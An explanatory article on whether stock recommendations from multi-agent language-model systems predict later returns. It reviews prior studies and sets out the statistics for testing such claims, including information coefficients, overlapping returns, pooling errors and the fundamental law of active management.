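# Do Investment Theses Written by Language Models Predict Stock Returns, and How Should Such Claims Be Tested?

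## What does it mean for an AI-written investment thesis to predict returns?

An investment thesis is a written argument for or against owning a stock. It usually covers how the company makes money, where its profits and debts are heading, what could go wrong, and whether the stock is worth its price, and it ends with a recommendation such as "buy" or "sell". Banks and fund managers have long paid human analysts to write these documents. In the last few years, developers have built software that uses language models to write them for hundreds of companies on a fixed schedule. In *Signal or Noise in Multi-Agent LLM-based Stock Recommendations?*, Fatouros and Metaxas (2026) describe MarketSenseAI, a commercial system from their own company that issues a monthly thesis on each of 467 large US companies.

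AI-written investment theses predict returns if stocks with better recommendations go on to earn more than stocks with worse ones over a stated period after the theses are written. The period here is usually one month.

### From documents to a score

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It answers a request by repeating that prediction many times. It can use information from its training text, which thins out or stops at the training cutoff, and from the documents that the developers include in the request.

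A language-model agent is a model inside a larger program that lets it do more than answer once. In *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, a survey of the field, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the term to systems that break a goal into smaller tasks, use outside tools such as databases, track their progress and revise their behaviour after feedback. In stock analysis, an agent is often simply a model with an assigned role. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) lists the instructions for one system that trades Tesla shares. Eight prompts set up specialists in subjects such as news, earnings and social media, and one of them begins "You are the NEWS Specialist for daily TSLA trading". A ninth sets up a "Chief Trading Officer", which makes the decision and is instructed to give news the most weight.

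MarketSenseAI has the typical design for a multi-agent equity system. As Fatouros, Metaxas and colleagues (2025), in *MarketSenseAI 2.0*, explain, four specialist agents each write an analysis of the same company:

- The news agent condenses each day's articles and merges them with its earlier summaries, so that an open court case stays in the account after the headlines stop.
- The fundamentals agent works from the company's accounts. It combines five quarters of figures with summaries of regulatory filings and of the calls in which managers answer analysts' questions.
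- The dynamics agent compares the stock's price history and its swings with those of competitors and the wider market.
- The macroeconomic agent summarises reports from investment banks and central banks on matters like interest rates and inflation.

A fifth agent merges the four texts into a thesis with a recommendation. The 2025 version chose among buy, hold and sell, and the 2026 version has five labels, from strong sell to strong buy. Turning the labels into numbers gives a score that a statistical test can use, though it is a coarse summary of a long text. When the developers added filings and call transcripts to the fundamentals agent's material, only about 5% of the recommendations changed.

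Other systems use finer scores and more layers. In *Toward Expert Investment Teams*, Miyazaki, Roberts and colleagues (2026) had analyst agents score 100 large Japanese companies from 0 to 100. A sector agent then adjusted the scores against those of similar companies, and a portfolio-manager agent combined the result with a view of the economy. Because a language model can give different answers to the same request, the researchers ran the system several times and took the median. Of the 17 multi-agent systems that Hua and colleagues compared, 15 combine the outputs of several agents into one decision.

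### Returns, benchmarks and alpha

A stock's return over a period is its gain or loss, including dividends, as a fraction of the starting price. Suppose a share costs $50 on the first Friday of March, pays a dividend of $0.50, and costs $51.50 on the first Friday of April. The one-month return is (51.50 + 0.50 − 50) / 50, or 4%. If the system wrote a thesis just before an investor bought the share at $50, this 4% is the thesis's forward return.

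Whether a 4% return is good depends on what else the money could have bought. The universe is the fixed list of stocks that the system could have chosen from on that date. An index, such as the S&P 500 for large US companies, tracks the value of a published list of stocks, and cheap funds copy it. The passive benchmark is the return from holding the whole universe, or an index, without choosing. A stock that gained 4% over the month was a poor pick if the universe gained 6%, but a very good one if the universe lost 3%.

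The test has to be relative because share prices tend to rise and fall together. In a strong month almost any list of "buys" makes money, and so does an index fund. The strong-buy picks of March 2025 that Fatouros and Metaxas tracked lost 8.30% over the following month, while the stocks they were chosen from lost 11.00%. The April picks gained 7.30%, against 10.55%. The March selection was therefore better, even though its buyers lost money. Picks must also be compared within a single date, because comparing a March pick with an April pick mostly measures the difference between the two months. However, a system that correctly told its users to sell everything before a crash would get no credit under a relative test.

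A portfolio can beat its benchmark because of factor exposure, which means that part of its return comes from favoring some broad group of stocks, such as large companies or recent winners, or from reacting more strongly than average to the market as a whole. If a portfolio tends to move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, a month in which the market gains 5% should bring it a gain of 6%. If it gained 7% instead, one percentage point remains, and alpha is the average of such remainders over many months. A full calculation also subtracts the interest on cash and allows for several factors at once. Separating alpha from factor exposure matters because an investor can get many factor exposures from a cheap fund, without any theses.

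Some researchers design the portfolio to remove the effect of market movements. Miyazaki and colleagues bought the stocks with the highest scores and sold short an equal number with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later, which makes money if the price falls. A general rise in the market then helps one half of the portfolio and hurts the other by roughly the same amount, so most of the remaining return comes from the choice of stocks.

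Researchers can test the system's predictions against returns in two ways. In a backtest, they give the system only the documents from a past date, say September 2023, collect its scores, and look up what the stocks did next. Repeating this for many dates quickly produces years of results, but the model's training text may have included the outcomes. In a forward test, they record every prediction before its outcome exists. This avoids that problem but is slow, since a year of monthly theses yields only twelve dates.

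### Four claims under one name

People who say that a system's theses "work" may mean any of these:

1. Accuracy: the thesis is right about the company.
2. Ranking: the scores put stocks in an order that matches their later returns better than chance.
3. Profit: a portfolio built on the scores beats a passive benchmark after trading costs.
4. Suitability: acting on the recommendation makes sense for a particular person.

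Each can be true while the next is false.

### Accurate, and already in the price

*Good news, false expectations?*, a research news item from AlphaGalileo, gives the example of a company that announces a 20% cut in its production costs. To put numbers on this, suppose that before the announcement investors expect a profit of $5 a share and pay 20 times that, or $100 a share. The cut will raise profit to $6 a share. Investors see this within the day, and the price rises to $120.

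Four weeks later, a language model writes a thesis on the company. It describes the cost cut correctly, forecasts a 20% rise in profit and recommends buying. An investor who follows the recommendation pays $120, a price that already reflects the 20% rise. If profit then rises only 14%, to $5.70, the share price falls to $114 at the same multiple and the investor loses 5%. The thesis was right that profit would improve, but the return was negative because returns depend on how results compare with the expectations already in the price.

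People often miss this step. *Mental Models of the Stock Market*, a survey study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, asked the public, private investors, finance professionals and academics to forecast returns after old news about company earnings. Most households inferred higher returns directly from higher expected earnings, whereas most academic experts regarded markets as efficient. A model that learned about investing from human writing could plausibly make the same inference as the households, though a survey of people cannot show that it does.

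OpenStax's *Efficient Markets*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes three degrees of market efficiency. In a weakly efficient market, prices reflect all past prices and trading volumes. In a semi-strong one, they reflect all public information, including company announcements, and in a strongly efficient one, they reflect private information as well. News, accounts, price history and economic reports are all public, so if large US stocks were efficient in the semi-strong sense, no thesis based on these sources could consistently earn a superior return, however good its reasoning. A claim of ranking skill therefore implies that prices omit some public information, unless the scores simply favour riskier stocks that earn more on average.

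Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, tracked prices around 4.57 million articles on about 3,000 US stocks. From five days before publication to the close of publication day, the average stock moved 0.58% in the direction of the news, after adjusting for the market. Twenty trading days later, the total move had shrunk to 0.20%. Some of that decline was unrelated to the news, since stocks with neutral coverage also drifted down. After correcting for the drift, they found that prices kept moving for weeks in the direction of hard figures such as earnings, but partly reversed after softer stories such as product launches. Most of the reaction to news is therefore already priced in, but some is not.

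*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in language models. Three commercial models read company news before the US market opened and judged how each stock would do. Their judgments had a small positive correlation (0.074 to 0.077) with the price move from the previous close to the open, and a correlation of about zero with the move after the open. The models had understood the news, but a trader who acted on their judgments at the open would have gained nothing. The study measured price moves over hours, so it does not rule out slower effects that a one-month thesis might catch.

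An investment thesis can describe bad news about a company accurately and still not indicate whether the stock will rise or fall next. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) reports that in the 20 trading days after a large US stock fell sharply on bad news, the stock dropped a further 10% in 31.2% of cases and regained at least half of the day's loss in 47.0%.

The investment firm Elm Wealth gave 118 young adults with finance training the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day early, with price reports blacked out, and let them bet on the US stock index and on government bonds. Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) reports that 51.5% of their calls were correct, barely better than chance. Five veteran traders got about 63% right. Five is a very small sample, but the gap suggests that the scarce skill is judging how news will affect prices.

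A score can also rank stocks well when the thesis behind it is wrong, so accurate ranking is not evidence that the stated reasons are the true ones. For example, if the system happens to favour stocks that have recently outperformed, and those stocks keep outperforming, its scores will predict returns whatever the thesis contains.

### A good ranking without a profit

Take a universe of five stocks and one month:

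| Stock | Score | Forward return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (strong buy) | +2% |
| B | 4 (buy) | +5% |
| C | 3 (hold) | +4% |
| D | 2 (sell) | +1% |
| E | 1 (strong sell) | −2% |

The rank correlation between score and return is 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, which would be extraordinary for real stocks over many months. But A, the strong buy, returned 2%, the same as the average of the five stocks, so an investor who bought only A would have matched the passive benchmark before costs and trailed it after costs. The scores were most useful for marking E as a stock to avoid. An investor who bought A and sold E short would have gained four percentage points, minus borrowing and trading fees.

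Trading costs can also cancel the gain from better stock selection. Suppose the picks beat the universe by 0.4 percentage points a month, but the investor replaces the whole portfolio each month, paying 0.25% to sell and 0.25% to buy. The costs come to about 0.5 points a month, which leaves the investor slightly behind the universe.

Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2001), in *Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?*, tested a strategy of buying the stocks that human analysts rated highest and selling short the ones they rated lowest. With daily adjustment, it earned an abnormal return of more than 4% a year before costs. But it required so much trading that the abnormal return after costs was not reliably above zero. Trading less often or reacting later lowered costs but also reduced the gain.

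Research on language models has often stopped short of this step. *Large Language Model Agent in Financial Trading* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 early papers and noted that few counted trading costs. Finding a signal is a core task for all 20 of the more recent systems in the survey by Hua and colleagues, while building a portfolio is a core task for eight and executing orders for three. A system that only finds a signal can support, at most, a claim about ranking.

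### A profit that does not suit the investor

A portfolio of strong buys can beat its benchmark after costs and still be a bad choice for some investors. Suppose it wins by three points a year, and in one of those years the benchmark loses 38% and the portfolio loses 35%. The claim of profit still holds, but a couple who had invested their house deposit and needed it back that autumn would have done better with a savings account. If the strong buys are mostly banks, a bank employee could lose both job and savings in the same bad year.

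Some systems consider the investor as well as the stock. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) describes FinArena, in which three agents study price series, news and company statements, and a final agent considers the investor's attitude to risk before it decides. The four analyses behind a MarketSenseAI thesis cover the company, its stock and the economy, but not the reader's debts, plans or other savings, so every reader gets the same recommendation.

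## Why might text predict returns, and what did earlier studies find?

The usual argument for why prices omit some public information is that investors have limited attention. Companies and news agencies publish far more than investors can read, so a price may at first reflect only part of what an announcement implies.

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, turn this into a formal model with two kinds of investor. If news makes a $100 stock worth $105, attentive investors recognize the full $5 gain at once, while inattentive ones at first recognize only $1. If the two groups carry equal weight, the price rises to $103, then gains the other $2 over the next days as the inattentive group catches up. Someone who reads the news correctly and buys at $103 earns that $2. Attentive investors do not close the gap immediately because random trading by others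 could push the price against them in the meantime. The model implies wider gaps in small companies, which few professionals find worth following, and after bad news, because betting on a fall requires short selling, which costs more and faces more regulation than buying.

The best-known case of slow absorption is post-earnings-announcement drift. After a company reports surprisingly good profits, its stock tends to keep rising for weeks, and after a bad surprise it tends to keep falling. Bernard and Thomas (1989) asked whether the cause was a delayed price response or a risk premium. The same question applies to most results in this field, since stocks that later earn more may have been riskier.

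Competition shrinks a drift once traders know about it, because they buy right after the announcement. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) found that signals tend to weaken after researchers publish them. Some of the weakening probably comes from traders copying the signals, and some from the original results being partly luck. Language models could speed up the copying, because anyone can pay to use the same model. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's model, if enough investors use sufficiently good language models, the price goes almost straight to $105 and the language models' readings lose their value as a signal.

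### From word lists to ChatGPT

Early researchers measured the tone of a text by counting words from a fixed list. *From words to returns*, a study of Japanese annual reports, traces this work to Tetlock (2007), who found that very pessimistic language in news columns preceded falls in market prices. That finding concerned the market as a whole, so investors could not use it to choose between stocks. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) built a word list specifically for finance, because general-purpose lists misclassified words in company filings. The word "liability", for example, sounds bad in ordinary English, but on a balance sheet it means an amount owed.

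Even a good list does not account for context. One headline in Lopez-Lira and Tang's data reads "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback". A commercial sentiment tool rated this as good news for Humana, but GPT-4 rated it as bad, explaining that Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover premium.

The first version of their paper appeared in April 2023, and the latest, from October 2025, covers 159,137 headline observations on 4,123 US companies between October 2021 and May 2024. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and decide whether each headline was good, bad or uncertain news for the company's stock price in the short term. They scored the answers 1, −1 and 0. Each day they bought the stocks with positive scores and sold short those with negative scores.

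Most headlines came out while the market was closed. For these, stocks with good scores beat stocks with bad scores between the close and the next open on 93.3% of days. Ordinary investors could not have earned that return, because prices had already moved by the time trading began. From the open onward, a portfolio that bought the stocks with good scores and shorted those with bad scores gained on only 58% of days, but it still averaged 0.34% a day before costs, assuming the recorded headline times are right. About three quarters of this return came from shorting stocks with bad news. Prices kept drifting in the direction of the news for about two days.

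It was also concentrated in small stocks. Moving from a neutral to a good score added about 0.09 percentage points to the next day's return for larger companies, and about 0.49 points for those in the bottom fifth by size. In the largest third of companies, prices did not drift after bad news. This is discouraging for a system like MarketSenseAI, which chooses among large companies.

The strategy also replaced nearly all its holdings every day. Without trading costs, it would have gained about 700% over the whole period. With costs of 0.10% for each purchase and sale combined, it gained somewhat more than 100%, and at 0.20% it made no profit.

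Prices showed significant drift the day after news about share dealing by company insiders, but not after earnings news, the standard example of news that prices absorb slowly. One day may be too short to detect the effect, since Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that drift after earnings news lasted for weeks.

The latest version reports a steep decline in the strategy's annualised Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above cash divided by the variability of its returns. The ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang regard this as consistent with investors adopting language models, but allow that market conditions could also have contributed. Adoption is a plausible explanation for the later declines but a weaker one for the first and largest. Some hedge funds were already using generative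 AI in 2022, but ChatGPT only came out that November. The 2021 figure is also based on a single quarter.

Not every early test was positive. *The Wall Street Neophyte*, also from April 2023, reports that ChatGPT struggled to beat logistic regression, a simple and much older statistical method, at predicting stock movements from tweets and past prices. The numerical inputs may explain the weaker result, since ChatGPT was better with text than with price series.

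Tan, Wu and Zhang (2023), in *Large Language Models and Return Prediction in China*, found a similarly brief effect in a market where individuals account for about 80% of daily trading. They converted 2.2 million news articles into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They fitted regressions to predict the next day's return from those numbers, and tested the forecasts on data from 2019 to 2023. Portfolios that bought the stocks with the most positive news and shorted those with the most negative earned between 35% and 67% a year, and prices reflected the information after two days.

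Those returns came from very weak forecasts. The average daily correlation between forecast and return across stocks was only 0.015 to 0.020. A trader can still make a lot of money from a correlation that small by trading many stocks every day. A system that writes monthly theses makes forecasts only twelve times a year, so it would need a much higher correlation to earn as much.

### A year instead of a day

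Lv (2025), in *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, looked for information that prices absorb over months. Lv used the language model LLaMA3-8B to convert 1.2 million brokerage analyst reports, published between 2000 and 2023, into embeddings. A regression refitted every month on earlier data then used the embeddings to predict each stock's return over the next 12 months. From 2005 on, the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts beat the tenth with the lowest by an average of 1.04 percentage points a month, of which 0.68 points was alpha.

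The forecasts worked better for the return over the next 12 months than for the next month alone, with t-statistics of 4.37 and 1.85. A t-statistic divides an estimate by its standard error, and researchers usually want a value of about 2 or more before they rule out chance.

Unlike the drift after headlines, this effect was stronger in large companies. Among them, stocks with the best forecasts later beat those with the worst by 4.14% in abnormal returns over a year, against 1.74% among small companies. Discussion of strategy, growth and valuation made up 15% of the text but accounted for 41% of the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, while financial analysis made up 37% of the text and accounted for 16%, perhaps because investors price in the figures quickly.

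The forecasts were also most useful after bad news, which Lv explains differently in two drafts. In the March 2025 draft, Lv argues that investors overreact to a weak quarter and that the price later recovers. In the July draft, Lv puts more weight on the slow spread of analysts' long-term insights. Both explanations imply that the stock will rise, so returns alone cannot show which is right.

In the Japanese study, *From words to returns*, the relationship was reversed for two of the three language models, and companies with more positive reports had lower returns. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash read the section of each annual report in which managers discuss their results, and divided 100 points between positive and negative sentiment. For each year from 2014 to 2023, the researchers bought the most positive fifth of companies, shorted the most negative fifth and held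 both for a year. After adjusting for the market, company size and share price relative to book value, the alpha was −5.95% a year with GPT's scores and −9.15% with Claude's. With Gemini's scores or word lists, the alpha could not be distinguished from zero.

The reversal is less reliable than it looks from those numbers. With every company weighted equally, GPT's result disappeared and Claude's weakened. Among the 100 largest companies, GPT's result was strong but Claude's was no longer significant. Betting against the companies the models scored as cheerful would have made money over the ten years after costs, but it would have lost money in four of those years with either model's scores.

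Optimistic text can predict either higher or lower returns, depending on whether investors react too little or too much to good news. If the news makes a stock worth $105 but the price rises only to $103, a further gain follows. If buyers push the price to $110, a fall follows. *Analysts’ Belief Formation in Their Own Words* (Ke, 2024) found both errors among professional analysts. Their short-term earnings forecasts reacted too little to most kinds of information, while their long-term forecasts reacted too much to some kinds, especially qualitative material about a company's operations and management. The source of the text probably matters too. Managers write their own annual reports, and a very cheerful one may reflect salesmanship more than the state of the business.

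A one-month forecast falls between the two-day drift and the one-year effects, so developers cannot assume whether positive text will be followed by higher or lower returns over that month.

### Classifying a text and writing a thesis

The four main studies differ in what the language model had to do, and in whether its training data may have covered the test years:

| Study | Who wrote the text | What produced the forecast | Return period | Test years in training data? |
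|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Lira and Tang | Journalists and companies | GPT-4's verdict on a headline | One day | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Chinese news sources | Regression on past returns | One day | No for BERT, the oldest model; possibly for newer ones |
| Lv | Brokerage analysts | Regression on past returns | 12 months | Yes, for most years |
| *From words to returns* | Company managers | The model's sentiment score | 12 months | Very likely, since the models date from 2024 |

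Overlap between a model's training data and the test period matters because the model may remember what happened to a company instead of forecasting it. In the Chinese study, BERT came out before the test period began, and its correlation of 0.016 was close to those of the newer models, so memory probably does not explain that result. Lv also tested the strategy after each model's training cutoff and found monthly returns of 1.59% to 2.70%, higher than in the full sample. However, the return data end in June 2024, which leaves at most 15 months for a model trained on data up to March 2023, and the March draft gives conflicting dates for the test. The Japanese researchers varied their portfolios, costs and sample years, but none of those checks tests for memory. Simple recall of winners would have tended to produce a positive sign, though, and they found a negative one.

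None of these models wrote an investment thesis. GPT-4 judged one headline at a time, without the company's accounts or share price, and the researchers measured the result within a day or two. Much of the material behind a MarketSenseAI thesis is weeks old when the system writes, so the drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang measured would already be over. To predict returns, the thesis has to contain something that investors have still not priced in.

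*ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) describes a strategy that used ChatGPT's reading of the news to forecast the whole stock market each month. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, against 0.30 for the market. Although its horizon is monthly, this study is not comparable either, because a market forecast can help an investor decide when to own stocks but does not rank them.

Of these studies, Lv's uses the documents most similar to investment theses written by language models. But human analysts supplied the arguments, and a regression fitted to years of past returns determined which arguments mattered for predicting returns. A language model that writes a thesis and labels it "buy" relies on its own judgment of what makes a stock attractive. In Lv's data, neither the tone of the reports nor changes in the analysts' recommendations significantly predicted returns over the following year.

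## How is the ranking of stocks scored against later returns?

Researchers usually measure ranking skill with the information coefficient (IC), the correlation between the scores a system gives a set of stocks and those stocks' later returns. The IC is 1 if the scores rank the stocks in exactly the order of their returns, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and around 0 if scores and returns are unrelated.

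Papers define IC differently. *AlphaDiverse* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for trading signals, uses "IC" for the Pearson correlation, which is calculated from the raw scores and returns, and "rank IC" for the Spearman correlation, which uses only their order. Here, IC means the Spearman version unless stated otherwise. *Which Past Matters?* (2026), a study of neural networks that forecast stock returns, reports an IC of 1.90%, which is a correlation of 0.019, not a return.

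### One date by hand

To compute the IC for one date, rank the stocks by score, rank them again by forward return, and take the difference d between each stock's two ranks. For N stocks without ties:

IC = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Here is an invented date with six stocks:

| Stock | Score | Forward return | Score rank | Return rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
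| A | 90 | +1% | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 80 | +4% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 70 | −2% | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 60 | +3% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 50 | −3% | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| F | 40 | +2% | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 28, so the IC is 1 − (6 × 28) / (6 × 35) = 0.20. Squaring gives extra weight to large misplacements. A and F, each three places off, account for 18 of the 28.

Now suppose another company makes a surprise takeover bid for F, and F returns +40% instead of +2%. F moves from third to first in the return ranking, and the IC falls from 0.20 to −0.14. The Pearson correlation falls much further, from 0.21 to −0.59, because it uses the full 40%. Jumps like this are common enough in real stock returns that a few companies could determine a test's result, which is the main reason to prefer ranks. The drawback is that ranks don't measure how much money is at stake. An investor who missed F missed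 a 40% gain, but the ranks show only that F had the highest return.

Zhang, Guo and Cao (2020) found in *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models* that the two correlations gave practically identical results, but they simulated normally distributed returns, which almost never contain such jumps.

An IC of 0.20 would be extraordinary if it lasted. Many portfolio managers regard 0.05 as good and 0.10 as very good, according to *Converting Scores into Alphas* (Gleiser and McKenna, 2010), a guide from the index and risk-model company MSCI Barra. The fewer the stocks, the larger the IC that luck alone can produce on a single date. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the scores are worthless and the stocks move independently, 95% of ICs will fall within about ±0.28 with 50 stocks, ±0.09 with 500, and ±0.03 with 5,000. With 500 stocks, an IC of 0.05 is therefore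 well within the 95% range, while 0.10 is just outside it.

### Combining many dates

Even a clear result on one date may not last, so researchers compute a separate IC for each date and average the results. Suppose that six monthly ICs are 0.08, −0.03, 0.05, 0.10, −0.06 and 0.04. Their mean is 0.03 and their standard deviation is 0.063. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the ICIR, here 0.48, which measures how steady the ranking skill is. Multiplying the ICIR by the square root of the number of dates, T, gives a t-statistic:

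t = ICIR × √T = 0.48 × √6 ≈ 1.2

That is well short of the usual threshold of about 2. The same ICIR over 24 months would give 2.3.

Two systems with the same mean IC can differ greatly in how much their IC varies over time. *LambdaRankIC* (Lin, Su and Yang, 2026) compared six models on monthly US stock data from 1964 to 2024. A neural network and a set of decision trees, both trained to predict returns, had almost the same mean IC (0.043 and 0.042). But the trees' IC varied far more from month to month, so their ICIR was 0.46, against 0.81 for the network.

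*AlphaPROBE* (2026), another paper on searching for signals, describes the ICIR as "akin to a t-statistic". This is misleading because the t-statistic is the ICIR multiplied by √T, where T is the number of dates. An ICIR of 0.3 is strong evidence from 200 dates (t = 4.2) but almost none from ten (t = 0.9). The paper also defines its rank IC as an absolute value, which suits a search for signals because the researcher can reverse a signal that ranks stocks backwards. When a system writes "buy", the direction is already fixed, so its IC has to keep its sign.

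The date-by-date method closely resembles one that Eugene Fama and James MacBeth published in 1973. For each month, they ran a regression across stocks to estimate how returns depended on the stocks' characteristics. They then used the variation in the monthly slopes to test whether the average slope differed from zero. Zhang and colleagues show that if a researcher rescales the scores and returns on a date to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the regression slope is the (Pearson) IC. Testing the mean IC is then a Fama-MacBeth test with the score as the only characteristic. With the regression, the researcher can also add company size or recent performance and check whether the scores predict anything beyond them.

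Both methods treat each date, rather than each stock, as one observation. Figures cited by Zhang and colleagues support this choice. Ranking 1,000 stocks by their performance over the previous 12 months gave a mean IC of 0.031 between 1978 and 2009, with a standard deviation of 0.19. If the stocks had moved independently and the ranking had been equally good every month, the standard deviation would have been about 0.03. Most of the variation came from differences between months, which adding more stocks does not average out.

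### Overlapping returns

More dates help only if they add new information. A system that writes theses every week produces 52 dates a year, but the one-month returns from successive dates overlap by about three weeks. A one-week crash in bank shares therefore affects four ICs in a row. With daily theses, successive one-month returns share 20 of their 21 trading days.

If the scores barely change from week to week, ICs based on four-week returns have correlations of about 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 with the ICs one, two and three weeks later. The variance of the mean IC is then 1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4 times what the formula for independent dates gives, so the t-statistic is twice as large as it should be. With ICs computed daily, it is about 4.6 times too large.

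The simplest remedy is to use dates whose return periods do not overlap. Fatouros and Metaxas did this by testing MarketSenseAI's theses from the first Friday of each month. The other remedy is to keep every date and use Newey-West standard errors. This method estimates the correlations between nearby ICs and enlarges the standard error to account for them, giving less weight to pairs of dates further apart.

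The researcher has to choose how many dates back the correction should reach. Using three dates in the weekly example, which seems the natural choice, leaves the t-statistic about 20% too high, because the declining weights raise the variance by a factor of 2.75 instead of 4. Reaching further back reduces that error but requires estimating more correlations from the same data, so the correction is unreliable with only a year or two of dates.

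### When pooling gives the wrong sign

Some researchers compute one correlation over all stock-date pairs at once. This pooled IC can point in the opposite direction from the IC on every single date. Take three stocks over two months:

| Month | Stock | Score | Forward return |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | A | 90 | +6% |
| April | B | 80 | +5% |
| April | C | 70 | +7% |
| May | A | 60 | −4% |
| May | B | 50 | −5% |
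| May | C | 40 | −3% |

In both months the IC is −0.5 and the stock with the lowest score had the highest return, so the system showed no skill in choosing among the three stocks. But the pooled IC is +0.66, because scores and returns were both higher in April. This might reflect some skill in timing the market, although two months allow only one comparison.

The p-value of a pooled IC is also usually too small, because the standard formula counts every stock-date pair as separate evidence. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the scores were worthless. If a system rates eight banks "buy" and an interest-rate decision lifts all of them, that is closer to one success than to eight. Suppose a test covers 74 stocks per date, and on any one date the correlation between stocks is 0.3 for returns and 0.2 for scores. The true standard error is then roughly 2.3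 times the formula's estimate. The date-level test avoids this problem because the eight banks can affect only one of the T ICs.

Fatouros and Metaxas estimated how much each thesis drew on the agent that analyses price history, and correlated this with forward returns. The pooled IC was negative and statistically significant (−0.069, p = 0.009), but the mean date-level IC was +0.019, not distinguishable from zero. Although they caution that pooled ICs indicate only a direction, the two methods gave different signs here.

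### Ties and missing labels

Ties are rare among scores from 0 to 100 but very common when each stock gets one of only five labels. In Fatouros and Metaxas' data on S&P 500 companies, 79% of the labels were "hold". The usual solution is to give tied stocks the average of the ranks they occupy. Suppose that in the six-stock example A is a strong buy, F is a sell and the other four are holds. The holds occupy ranks 2 to 5, so each gets 3.5. The short formula doesn't work when there are ties. Here it gives an IC of 0, while the correct method, a Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks, gives −0.17.

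Ties also lower the highest IC that a system can reach. Stocks labelled "hold" all get the same score but have different returns, so even perfect labels leave much of the ordering unexplained. In a large universe the maximum is √(1 − Σp³), where p is the share of stocks with each label. Five equally common labels would allow an IC of 0.98, but with MarketSenseAI's actual shares the maximum is 0.71. The concentration on "hold" therefore lowers the maximum much more than the small number of labels does.

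If the system's underlying opinions had an IC of 0.05, its labels would have an IC of only about 0.036. The random variation in the IC stays the same, so the skill becomes harder to detect. On a date when every stock gets the same label, the IC is undefined and the researcher has to skip that date.

Dropping stocks with certain labels before computing the IC changes what it measures. Fatouros and Metaxas kept only the buys and strong buys, about 74 stocks on an average date, because the system does not recommend buying the others. Their IC shows whether strong buys beat buys, but not whether either group beat the holds. If strong buys returned 1%, buys 0.5% and holds 2%, this IC would be positive even though the holds did best. The IC also leaves out mistakes at the bottom of the list, where the strong sells gained an average of 2.98% in the following month.

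### What an IC is worth in money

A standard approximation converts an IC into a return:

expected excess return = IC × volatility × standardised score

A stock's expected excess return, meaning its return above the average of the universe, is the IC times volatility times the stock's standardised score. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns across stocks in that month, and the standardised score is the number of standard deviations by which a stock's score exceeds the average score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth of stocks have an average standardised score of 1.75. With an IC of 0.03 and a monthly volatility of 8%, they should beat the universe by 0.03 × 8% × 1.75 = 0.42% a month, or about 5% a year, before trading costs.

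Individual months are much less predictable. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 stocks with a true IC of 0.03, the highest-scoring fifth of stocks did worse than the lowest-scoring fifth in 28% of trials.

The timing of good and bad ICs matters too. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* (Qian and Hua, 2004) shows that the return in each period depends on the IC multiplied by the spread of returns across stocks. Suppose the IC is 0.06 in a calm month, when the spread is 5%, and −0.03 in a turbulent month, when the spread is 14%. The mean IC is positive, but the top-ranked tenth of stocks gains about 0.5% relative to the universe in the first month and loses about 0.7% in the second.

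The formula comes from the investment researcher Richard Grinold, whose version used each stock's own volatility. Gleiser and McKenna apply that version to analysts' ratings, so if two stocks have the same rating, the more volatile one gets the more extreme forecast. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, objects that this rule is valid only for forecasts estimated from each stock's history. Menchero argues that a manager who sorts stocks into five ratings can assign an expected return to each rating. This seems the better approach for AI-written theses as well, because it does not assume that expected return rises by the same amount from hold to buy as from buy to strong buy.

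### How many bets are independent?

Grinold and Ronald Kahn's "fundamental law of active management" relates the IC to the information ratio, which is a portfolio's average return above its benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess:

information ratio ≈ IC × √(number of independent bets)

This is why the Chinese news strategy could earn so much from very weak daily forecasts. A system that rates 467 stocks every month appears to make 5,604 bets a year. With an IC of 0.03, its annual information ratio under the law would be about 2.2, which is implausibly high.

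The number of independent bets is easy to overstate. Menchero writes that many practitioners wrongly count each stock as an independent bet, which is correct only if the returns left after removing the benchmark's influence are uncorrelated. Twenty bank ratings that all rest on the same view of interest rates are close to a single bet. Similarly, a "buy" that the system repeats for six months because nothing has changed should not be counted as six separate decisions.

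Menchero also describes a correction by Zhuanxin Ding and Douglas Martin that caps the information ratio at the ICIR, which is the mean IC divided by the standard deviation of the IC, however many stocks the investor adds. If the mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the cap is 0.3 a month, or about 1.0 a year. With 467 stocks, the corrected formula gives an information ratio of 0.94 a year, so adding more stocks would raise it very little.

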